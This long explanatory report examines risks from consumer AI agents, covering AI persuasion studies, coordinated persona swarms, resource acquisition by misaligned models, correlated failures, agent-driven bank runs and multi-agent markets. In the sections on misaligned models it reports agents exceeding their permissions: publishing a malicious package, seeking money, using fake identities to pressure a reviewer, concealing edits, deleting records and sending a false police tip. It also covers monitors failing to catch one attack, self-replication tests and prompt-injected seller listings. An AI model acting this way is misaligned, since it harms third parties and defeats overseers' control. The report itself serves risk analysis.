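*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults. The version tuned most heavily for persuasion moved people's agreement with a political statement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. In a follow-up one month after some of the conversations, around 40% of the original effect remained. If the 16-point shift faded at the same rate, about six points would be left.

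People are harder to persuade about a choice they have already thought about. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one that supported Donald Trump shifted likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, at around 10 points.

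Reading someone's messages would help an agent persuade them only if it can use personal details, and the evidence that it can is mixed. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues set up online debates with 900 people. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as their age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation had a much smaller benefit, averaging less than one point.

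Both studies gave the models fairly limited information. Neither tested an agent with access to years of someone's email and information about whose opinions they respected. This extra information might make a large difference or almost none. The models tested are also well out of date, and current ones are probably at least as persuasive.

The participants had agreed to have a conversation, whereas people on social media can scroll past. An unauthorised experiment on Reddit came closer to real conditions. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a forum where users award points to commenters who persuade them. According to their draft results, the AI accounts earned points three to six times as often as human commenters. Some accounts used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.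 The forum's users are unusually willing to change their minds, so the results may not carry over to a family group chat.

### From one conversation to a swarm

One operator running thousands of AI personas could reach more people than a single persuasive account can. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder et al., Science, 2026) describes what might happen. Each persona would keep a consistent identity and memory, and together they could adjust to people's reactions and make a fringe opinion look like one that many people had reached independently. The paper proposes defences that include continuous monitoring for coordinated accounts and better ways to prove that an account belongs to a human.

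This is a forecast, because researchers have measured how far one conversation can shift one person's answers, but not whether a swarm can change an election result. The effects of many messages probably don't simply add up, since people ignore much of what they see and the other side can run its own campaign. But experiments with one chatbot can't capture the influence of apparent consensus, which is the main thing a swarm would provide.

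Consumer agents could make swarms harder to detect because they would post from real people's accounts. These accounts have more history and more friends than new fake ones, and would pass a check that a human owns them. But hijacking thousands of people's agents is much harder than registering fake accounts, and the owners or their friends might soon notice strange political posts. Paying people to let their agents post could be easier, since the owners would have no reason to complain.

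### When one company owns the agent and the network

Meta ran Robb's agent, the marketplace where he listed the keyboard, and the messaging service the agent used to reach the buyer. This has some safety advantages. Meta can tell which replies Muse wrote, so it could label them reliably, and it could hold back a home address until the seller confirms. OpenAI can't add a label to Facebook's screens, and Facebook might not know that one of OpenAI's agents wrote a message.

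The drawback is that fewer companies have a reason to object. Meta would want to stop another company's agent from flooding Facebook with messages, but if Muse did it, Meta would have to restrain a product it is trying to get more people to use. Signal, as Paul noted, competes with Meta's WhatsApp. When Muse reads a Signal conversation, Meta receives information from people who may have chosen Signal partly to avoid Meta.

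Public pressure can work when people see how their data is used. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amid Criticism, Meta Reins in New AI Tool* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Meta withdrew a feature that used public Instagram content in AI-generated images, less than a week after launching the tool it belonged to. An agent's private memory is much less likely to provoke such a reaction, because the people whose data it holds can't see it.

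Owning the network also makes influence easier. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) describes a test that Facebook ran on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Some users saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had clicked "I voted". They were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than users who saw the reminder without the pictures. The effect on any one person was tiny, but the researchers estimated that the messages produced about 340,000 extra votes, mostly through users' friends.

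An agent could influence its user earlier, while they are still deciding what to write. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and both their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards leaned towards that side.

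There is no public evidence that Meta has used Muse to steer anyone's opinions. Muse carries no advertising, although Meta is exploring ways to earn money from commerce through it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Commercial steering seems more likely than political steering because it has an obvious payoff and would be harder to notice. If Muse suggested Marketplace a little more often than eBay, a user would probably think it had found a good deal.

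## What could a misaligned model do with money and accounts?

A misaligned action is one a model takes in pursuit of a goal that its user and developer would not have allowed. Unlike ordinary mistakes, such as ordering the wrong filter, misaligned actions may become more effective as models become more capable. With money and accounts, a misaligned model could rent computers, pay people to help it and impersonate its user. There is no good public evidence that a consumer agent has done this to serve a goal of its own. In tests during 2026, however, models took unauthorised actions against real people and companies to finish their tasks, and one searched for money while doing so.

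### How the argument works

The basic argument is older than these products. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire resources, because resources help with almost any goal. Applied to consumer agents, it goes like this:

1. A model develops a goal that nobody intended, and needs resources and helpers to achieve it.
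2. Money buys computing power, online services and human labour.
3. Accounts supply an identity that others trust and a way to reach people.
4. Consumer products supply all of this to copies of the same model in millions of places at once.

The argument assumes that models can have unwanted goals that money would help with. Developers mostly train models to complete the tasks users set, so a model may have no lasting goals. But some tests have found models acting on motives of their own. Case studies Anthropic published in 2026 include agents altering records and hiding a code change. In the company's earlier tests, models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage, although Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. Researchers designed these scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, so the results are poor evidence of how often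 it happens.

A misaligned model would also need something useful to buy. Suppose an agent misspends an entire $200 weekly grocery budget on computing power. If a high-end AI chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the budget would pay for one chip for less than three days. The model couldn't copy itself onto the chip without its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, which stay on the developer's servers. Paying a person might be more useful, since a person can collect a parcel or make a phone call.

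A user's accounts help a misaligned agent only if other people and companies take the agent for the user, and they often do. The man who went to collect a keyboard from Matt Robb thought he was messaging Robb rather than Robb's agent. An agent with access to someone's inbox may also find copies of the documents that companies use to check identity.

Millions of copies of a misaligned model would have much more power if they worked towards the same end. Their shared training might make them behave alike, but each consumer agent has its own user, tasks and memory. To pool the money they control, the copies would need a common plan or some way to communicate.

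A model could gather power across many households only if all of this were true. A less dramatic version of the problem can arise with just a difficult task and a persistent agent that has access to a saved card.

### The model that went looking for money

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside company. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data belonging to a fictional target. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking that it applies to its public models, as is standard in such tests.

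Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, to get its target to install it. It needed an email address to do this, and a phone number to register the address. It tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to pay for a number, but failed. It eventually registered an email address without paying and published the package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

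This is a very small example of the resource argument. Nobody had told the model to acquire money. It looked for some because its plan required it, and it showed no sign of seeking money for anything except the phone number. The attempt failed partly because the model had no easy access to money, which an agent logged in to a shop with a saved card would have had.

Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the internet it was using was a simulation, but Anthropic doubts that this explains its behaviour. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Adding more signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not significantly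 change its actions. It abandoned its original route only when researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that it was connected to the public internet.

Anthropic identified two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even if this could cause harm. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, and deleted some of the company's records. In a separate incident, an internal research model stopped its attack once it realised the systems were real. Its decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran the situation.

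In an Anthropic experiment, researchers reminded Mythos 5, which was already engaged in an attack, to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A consumer might tell an agent at 9 p.m. not to sign up for anything and leave it to work overnight, and the agent might take hundreds of steps before reaching a sign-up page. Figures from an attack may not carry over to shopping, but they are a reason not to rely on an instruction alone.

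### Fake identities and a false police tip

In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. This is reassuring because a model that acts openly is much easier to stop than one that hides its actions, though another incident that summer weakens that reassurance.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations across ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

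In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the volunteer who reviewed the project's changes. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

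The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Like Anthropic, AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking, and it deliberately allowed internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made it seem that the agent could not succeed without going beyond its task. This probably encouraged rule-breaking, but the model also broke rules in some runs where it had the information it needed.

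Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The September assessment's finding of no concealment therefore applies only to its four incidents, not to the models in general.

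AISI's researchers later recreated the exercise in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers got similar results with other companies' models.

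The fake identities didn't persuade the reviewer, but a real person's account, with years of history and friends who trust it, might have been more convincing. This is a reason to worry about access to accounts at least as much as access to money.

Some incidents happened outside hacking exercises. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around limits on what they could fetch. Some got around a restriction to reach data that normally required a fee or an access token. Several cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

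Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy things, open or sign in to accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms.

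This looks more like carelessness than a hidden goal, since filling in a form was close to what the model was instructed to do. But the model still invented evidence in a murder case. The police marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it.

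Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Consumer agents need live internet access to shop. They have safeguards that some of the tests lacked, and a user who may notice when something goes wrong. But it is a little worrying that a developer found its monitoring inadequate for tests it had designed itself, when consumers' agents visit the same kinds of website every day.

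### How well models can acquire resources

A model that is willing to gather resources might not be good at it. AISI measures this ability with RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy of themselves and keeping it running. A model could use those stronger skills to misuse a consumer's accounts, and it wouldn't need to copy itself to do so.

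AISI thought that models at the time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tests simplify each task and a model would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. A model with an independent 60% chance of completing each step of a five-step plan would finish the plan about 8% of the time. At 90% per step, it would finish 59% of the time, so moderate improvements on single tasks can make a model much more likely to complete the whole plan.

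Those results are more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since. The incidents of July 2026 are in some ways better evidence because they happened on the real internet. Mythos 5 failed to get money but did get an email address and a PyPI account, and in AISI's exercise it created several identities. Real websites stopped some but not all of its attempts.

A consumer agent would start well ahead of this because it already has an email address, and perhaps a phone number and a payment card, all belonging to a person who has passed the checks.

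### What developers report about permissions

Anthropic's system cards describe milder versions of the same behaviour. In its 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's alignment as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and better than that of most earlier Claude models, but acknowledged that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. This warning understated the problem. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment as severe as in the PyPI incident.

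Some reported behaviour is closer to what a consumer might encounter. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 sending emails without permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing and justified it, after earlier calling the practice unethical. An agent that sells things for its user could also take part in price-fixing.

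Such behaviour seems to be rare in everyday work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 of its responses, and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than one in 500,000. If 10 million agents each produced 20 responses a day, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 20,000 cases a day. Most would probably be trivial, and the true rate could be well below one in 10,000.

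Newer models also seem to behave better. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 showed less risky behaviour on its own initiative than its predecessor. In a recreation of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before acting, the newer models always stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real system.

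TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* summarises a Guardian article about a study that found nearly 700 real-world cases of agents acting against their users' orders. Reported misbehaviour rose fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. Many more people started using agents in that period and the subject got more attention, so the rate per user may not have risen.

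Nearly all the detailed evidence concerns Claude models, not the ones behind dots and Muse. In AISI's exercise, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took fewer unauthorised actions than Mythos 5, and did so in one of its 35 runs. That is encouraging for users of dots, but it was a single exercise.

### Short sessions, small budgets and logs

A consumer agent has few opportunities to carry out an elaborate scheme, because it usually works on small jobs with small budgets and the company keeps a record of what it does. Anthropic also considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

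Small budgets provide real protection, especially if software outside the model enforces them. ChatGPT Wallet's approval step provides more, because the model would need the user's approval to buy something like a phone number.

The point about short sessions is already out of date, because the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours and OpenAI designed dots to be always on. A dot may work for only a few minutes at a time, but it can return to the same job for weeks.

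Logs help only if someone reads them in time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found three incidents. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. A later search covered 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to review, and the search found no other incident as serious.

A monitor can also make the same error as the model it is watching. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, like those it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They would have caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed the PyPI attack, because they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions while the model is working caught such behaviour reliably. Blocking is clearly better for payments, since a log can only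 show where the money went after it has been sent.

### Would anyone notice a missing $2?

Banks and card networks screen payments for fraud, and they would probably stop an agent that suddenly tried to send $5,000 to a stranger. Smaller payments are harder to catch, especially if the agent is logged in to the customer's account at a shop they often use.

If a million agents each spent $2 a month on something their users hadn't requested, the total would be $2 million a month, enough to rent more than 900 AI chips around the clock at $3 an hour per chip. Many people would overlook a $2 charge. In 2010, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against a scheme that had put around $10 million in false charges on more than a million payment cards, in amounts of $10 or less. The scheme ran for several years, and most of the cardholders never disputed the charges.

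The scheme's organisers needed a network of front companies and people to move the money. A model would need something similar, because a million payments to one new business would look very strange. Even if only one user in 1,000 complained, the bank or AI company would receive 1,000 complaints a month about the same thing.

An AI company also has information that the banks in 2010 lacked. It can compare what its agents bought with what their users requested, across all its users at once. If it did this regularly, it would probably catch the million-agent scheme within weeks, but the scheme might last longer if the company waited for complaints.

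A smaller scheme would be easier to miss. With 5,000 agents, the same $2 charge would raise $10,000 a month and lead to about five complaints. But $10,000 would rent only four or five chips, which wouldn't add much to what a large AI company's model already has. To raise a useful amount, the model would have to take enough for people to notice.

This makes large-scale theft by consumer agents seem unlikely for now. But a single agent could still spend a few dollars to get past an obstacle, as Mythos 5 tried to do, and a bank would have almost no chance of spotting it.

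### Easier routes inside companies

A model deliberately seeking power would have better options than consumers' accounts. AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments, and some of those models work close to large amounts of computing power. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report focused on how a model with powerful access inside an organisation might exploit or tamper with its systems. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had earlier put the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible".

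This is a good reply to the idea that consumer payments are the one thing a model lacks to take over, but it is less convincing about accounts. Access to a company's servers doesn't give a model the trust of a user's family or a way into thousands of group chats, so a model that needed people's cooperation might find consumer accounts more useful than servers.

The reply also assumes that a misaligned model would compare its options and pick the best one. The models in the 2026 incidents instead used whatever was nearby while trying to finish a task. If a consumer agent behaves the same way, a better target elsewhere won't protect the person whose card the agent has.

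A user might ask an agent to buy two tickets to a concert that limits each customer to one. A reckless agent might use details from the user's inbox to open a second account in a relative's name. The agent would have no secret goal, and the user might be pleased, but the relative would not have agreed and the venue could cancel both tickets.

### Failing instead of finding a way round

In that example, the agent should report that it could get only one ticket. Some developers want to make this an explicit rule. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires the company's models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

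The rule addresses the most common problem in the incidents, a model continuing after it had run out of permitted options. It would be harder to apply where the limit is unclear. Haiku, for example, did something harmful that wasn't on its list of forbidden actions. A broader rule, such as never making a false statement to a stranger, would have covered both the police tip and the fake identities.

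Training a model to follow the rule may also conflict with making it useful. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and users often want an agent to persist, for example by trying another shop when the first is out of stock. The model has to learn the difference between trying another shop and opening an account in someone else's name, and developers would need to test it on tasks that have no permitted solution. Anthropic has added one such task to its testing before release, a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside its limits. A consumer version could ask an agent for a $300 flight when the cheapest one costs $400, and leave a second saved card where the agent could use it.

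## What changes when very many people use the same agent?

Suppose that 100 million people each have an agent that takes 10 actions a week, and that one action in 100,000 does harm, such as paying the wrong person. Each agent would do harm on average once in nearly 200 years. But together the agents would take a billion actions a week, and about 10,000 of those would do harm.

The numbers are made up, and the real rate could be much higher or lower. They still show that the average is a poor guide to how bad the worst week could be.

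### Scattered mistakes and shared failures

If the agents' mistakes are independent of one another, the weekly total hardly varies. Its standard deviation is about 100, the square root of 10,000, so roughly 95% of weeks would have between 9,800 and 10,200 harmful actions. A company could plan for that by hiring enough support staff and setting aside money for refunds.

A shared failure is a fault that affects many users' agents at once because they run the same model and software. Suppose that each week there is a 1% chance of a fault that causes a million harmful actions, and that no harmful actions happen otherwise. The average is 10,000 harmful actions a week, but the company would have about a 59% chance of getting through a whole year without any. If the fault did occur, staff who could handle 10,000 complaints a week would need almost two years to clear the backlog.

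A model update or a redesigned checkout page at a popular shop could cause a failure like this. Muse seems to have invented bank balances, which may have been a mild example if the prompts built into the agent were to blame.

Shared software also makes faults easier to fix. If the million harmful actions were spread evenly over the week and the company stopped the fault after an hour, only about 6,000 would happen. Nobody can correct a million people's bad habits that quickly. But the company couldn't take back messages its agents had already sent, and it might not recover the payments.

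### What a trial can miss

Suppose the company first tries the agent with 5,000 people for four weeks, and they generate 200,000 actions. If mistakes are independent, the company should expect two harmful actions, and there is about a 14% chance that none occur. Even if two do occur, the company may not learn of them unless someone notices and reports them.

The company can deal with this by recruiting more users. With 7,500, the trial would have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful action.

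Adding users to a trial would hardly help the company detect the shared failure. If the fault appears in one week out of 100, a four-week trial has about a 4% chance of including a week with the fault, whether it has 5,000 users or five million. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the company would have to run the trial for nearly six years.

It could try to provoke the fault instead of waiting for it, by changing the layout of test shops, cutting the agent's connection halfway through a payment, or giving the agent a wrong date. This works only for triggers that someone has thought of.

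Some faults also depend on the number of users. An agent that always tries to book the 7 p.m. table at the best-reviewed restaurant in town would do well in a small trial. If 50,000 people there used it, nearly all of them would fail to get the table.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem in which nine agents could each request service A, request service B or wait. A could complete six jobs and B two, so a group did best if its agents split between them. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. With two of the models, agents chose A and B at nearly the same overall rates in both kinds of group, but the groups whose agents had different numbers completed markedly more jobs.

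When the agents shared an input, they tended to make the same choice, and too many of them went to one service. A developer could reduce this by giving each user's agent its own random number to break ties, which would spread the agents across different restaurants, for example, without making any single agent smarter.

### Why attackers prefer popular software

An attack is also worth more when more people use the same software. Suppose a criminal spends $50,000 finding an email that hijacks one agent in 1,000 and steals $100 each time. Against a product with 100,000 users, the email would bring in $10,000, so the criminal would lose money. Against one with 10 million users, about as many as had set up Muse by October, it would bring in $1 million.

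Unlike a scammer who targets people, the criminal can also test the email privately on a copy of the target, by subscribing to the same product and attacking their own agent. An email that works there will probably work on some other people's agents, because they run the same model.

To measure how much the choice of model matters, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents shopped for customers and other agents sold for restaurants and building contractors. Some sellers' descriptions contained false claims or instructions aimed at the shopping agents. Agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models often followed the instructions and sent every payment to the manipulative seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. These models are now old, but current ones probably still differ in which attacks they resist.

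This suggests an argument for using a variety of models, since a trick that works on one may fail on others. But the people in the experiment would have been safer if they had all used Sonnet 4.5 than if they had used a mixture. Variety helps most when nobody knows which model has a weakness.

Scale also helps defenders, because one update can protect every user. If an attacker sends the same email to millions of people, someone will probably report it. The attacker therefore has to choose between targeting many people before the company reacts and targeting a few people for longer.

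### Moving idle money out of banks

Agents can cause problems in combination even when each one works correctly. Many people keep more money than they need in a checking account that pays almost no interest, because moving it is tedious. An agent could move the spare money every night and bring it back before the rent is due.

US banks have warned regulators about this, Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. The average checking account pays 0.1%, while the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, expected agents to find accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined annual earnings.

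That $47 billion would go to the banks' customers. Someone with $5,000 to spare would earn about $200 a year at 4%, compared with $5 at 0.1%. This is one of the clearest benefits a consumer agent could offer, and banks have an interest in calling it a danger.

The banks' argument has some merit, though, because they use cheap deposits to fund loans. If they lose those deposits, they might charge borrowers more or introduce account fees, which could leave customers with only a few hundred dollars to spare worse off. But if money moves gradually, banks can compete for it by raising their deposit rates, as they would with any well-informed customers.

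A sudden move of deposits is much more dangerous than a gradual one. Suppose a bank's customers have $4 billion that their agents would move elsewhere. If each agent checks rates once a month, and the checks are spread evenly across the month, about $130 million leaves each day, and the bank has time to raise its rates or borrow. If every agent reacts to the same headline, the whole $4 billion could leave before the bank's managers have met to discuss it.

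Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, warned on 16 November 2026 that agents could watch for differences in interest rates or signs of trouble and move deposits fast enough for a bank run to develop in minutes (Bot Mutiny, *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs*, 2026). Agents have not caused such a run, but large banks have already reported agents trying to act inside customers' accounts. Barr gave no figure for how often this happens.

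Bank runs can already happen quickly without agents. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. More than 90% of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit for federal insurance, so customers had good reason to hurry. Most households keep less than that in the bank and would get their money back if it failed. A well-informed agent would therefore have little reason to join a run on their behalf, although it might still move their money to get a better rate or because it misunderstood a rumour.

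Practical limits also make an agent-driven bank run harder. Many US bank transfers take at least a day, banks limit how much a customer can send at once, and several of the largest banks refuse to let outside agents move money. A run on one of those large banks looks unlikely at the moment, but it would become more plausible if banks gave agents access and instant transfers became normal.

How similarly the agents would act is harder to predict. People using the same agent may give it different instructions about risk or need their money at different times. But many people will never change the default settings. If the default is to move money whenever another account pays half a percentage point more, millions of agents could do so on the same morning. Delaying each transfer by a random few days would cost a saver with $5,000 pennies in interest and give the bank time to respond.

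### What financial authorities have said

Financial authorities have mostly written about AI that banks and traders use themselves. In late 2025, Canadian authorities held a workshop on AI and financial stability. OSFI, the country's banking regulator, reported that most participants thought AI could increase the risks unless firms took precautions.

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed 12 practices for firms adopting AI, according to TechInformed (2026). In its consultation report, the FSB warned that institutions relying on a few providers and shared models could behave alike and make a downturn worse, as The Asian Banker reported. Barr made a similar point about traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

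The same reasoning applies to consumers' agents, perhaps with more force, because households, unlike banks, usually have no risk managers who can overrule a model. But a household moves much less money than a trading desk, so many households would have to act together to have the same effect.

These warnings are informed judgements about what could happen, and none comes with a measured probability. In its report on Barr's speech, 信報財經新聞, the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (2026), mentioned a survey from the Federal Reserve's financial stability report in which about 87% of respondents named AI as a major risk. The survey shows widespread concern, but it doesn't measure the probability of harm either, and it covers far more than consumer agents.

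Barr wanted banks to verify that a customer has agreed to the specific action an agent is taking, and he also wanted technical limits on what agents can do. Verification would slow a bank run only if customers had to confirm each transfer. If they had given standing permission months earlier, the bank could run out of cash even if every transfer was properly authorised.

### Did agents cause the November outages?

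Agents probably haven't overloaded any large systems, on the evidence so far. Several large systems failed within a week in November 2026, when companies such as JPMorgan and Amazon were trying to keep agents out. Ma suggested that the network upgrades this required "may be contributing" to the outages. Even if that's right, it would mean that the work of blocking agents contributed to the failures, not that agents overloaded the systems.

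The known causes were different, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026). The Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the US after a failure that its initial investigation traced to two sites, including one where a contractor had been installing a router. Chase had a software bug, and Apple blamed a faulty internal update. Microsoft's email failure was the largest of the four, affecting more than 70 countries for almost 24 hours.

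Downdetector, a site where people report services that aren't working, received 6.4 million US reports in seven days, four times as many as in a typical week. Mark Giles, research director at the company that owns it, thought the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence". Large outages have become less common in its US and UK data since about 2022. But Downdetector's data don't show what causes an outage, so they can't rule out a common cause.

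The evidence is better for another link between AI and the banking outages. Recent models find security flaws faster than companies can safely fix them, and a rushed fix can break something else. Senator Mark Warner's office connected such fixes to the banking outages and to an outage at the National Security Agency (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Bank of America's chief executive also blamed such fixes for the recent banking problems (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). The bank had 3,000 of its own staff working on security flaws and had hired another 1,000 contractors.

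This explanation is fairly well supported for the banks, because it comes partly from people who run them. They may also prefer it to admitting that their systems were badly maintained. It is less convincing for the whole week of outages. The Trump administration said there was "zero" sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

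Agents could still make an outage worse. When a bank's website stops working, a person might reload the page a few times and then give up. If a million agents each tried again every ten seconds, the site would get 100,000 extra requests a second while engineers were trying to restart it. The standard remedy is to make software wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, so that the requests don't all arrive together. Developers of consumer agents can build this in quite easily.

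An outage at the company that runs the agent could also stop millions of agents at once, and some users would miss payments they had stopped thinking about. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, has urged financial and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026). Bailey was writing about cyberattacks, but his advice applies equally well to a faulty update.

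### When agents deal with one another

As agents spread, they will increasingly deal with other people's agents as well as ordinary websites. Researchers have started to simulate this, and some of the problems they found don't appear when one agent works alone.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, up to 100 customers' agents bought from up to 300 businesses' agents. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked them questions and accepted an offer. When the researchers gave agents the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result.

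Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. This gave the fastest seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases. With 100 results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

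One impatient buyer has almost no effect on a market. If nearly all buyers take the first offer, a restaurant gains more by replying faster than by cutting its prices, and even people who shop for themselves could pay more. Bansal and colleagues didn't let sellers learn from earlier sales, so their experiment didn't test whether sellers would respond this way. The result also matters less for today's consumers, whose agents mostly read shops' published prices. If sellers' agents become common, a buyer's agent could collect offers for five minutes before comparing them.

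*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested much newer models in situations closer to ordinary life. In one, four to 16 people each had an agent, and the agents had to place a shared food order or book a place for the group to stay. One person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent working for the whole group honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

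The separate agents usually passed the request on. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of cases, but had it in view when it paid in only 47% to 67%, and it often checked out with unread messages. Agents also overrode other people's choices in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the team runs, for example by removing an item that someone had asked for. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent made an unsupported claim about a person, according to an AI judge whose ratings the researchers had not checked against human ones.

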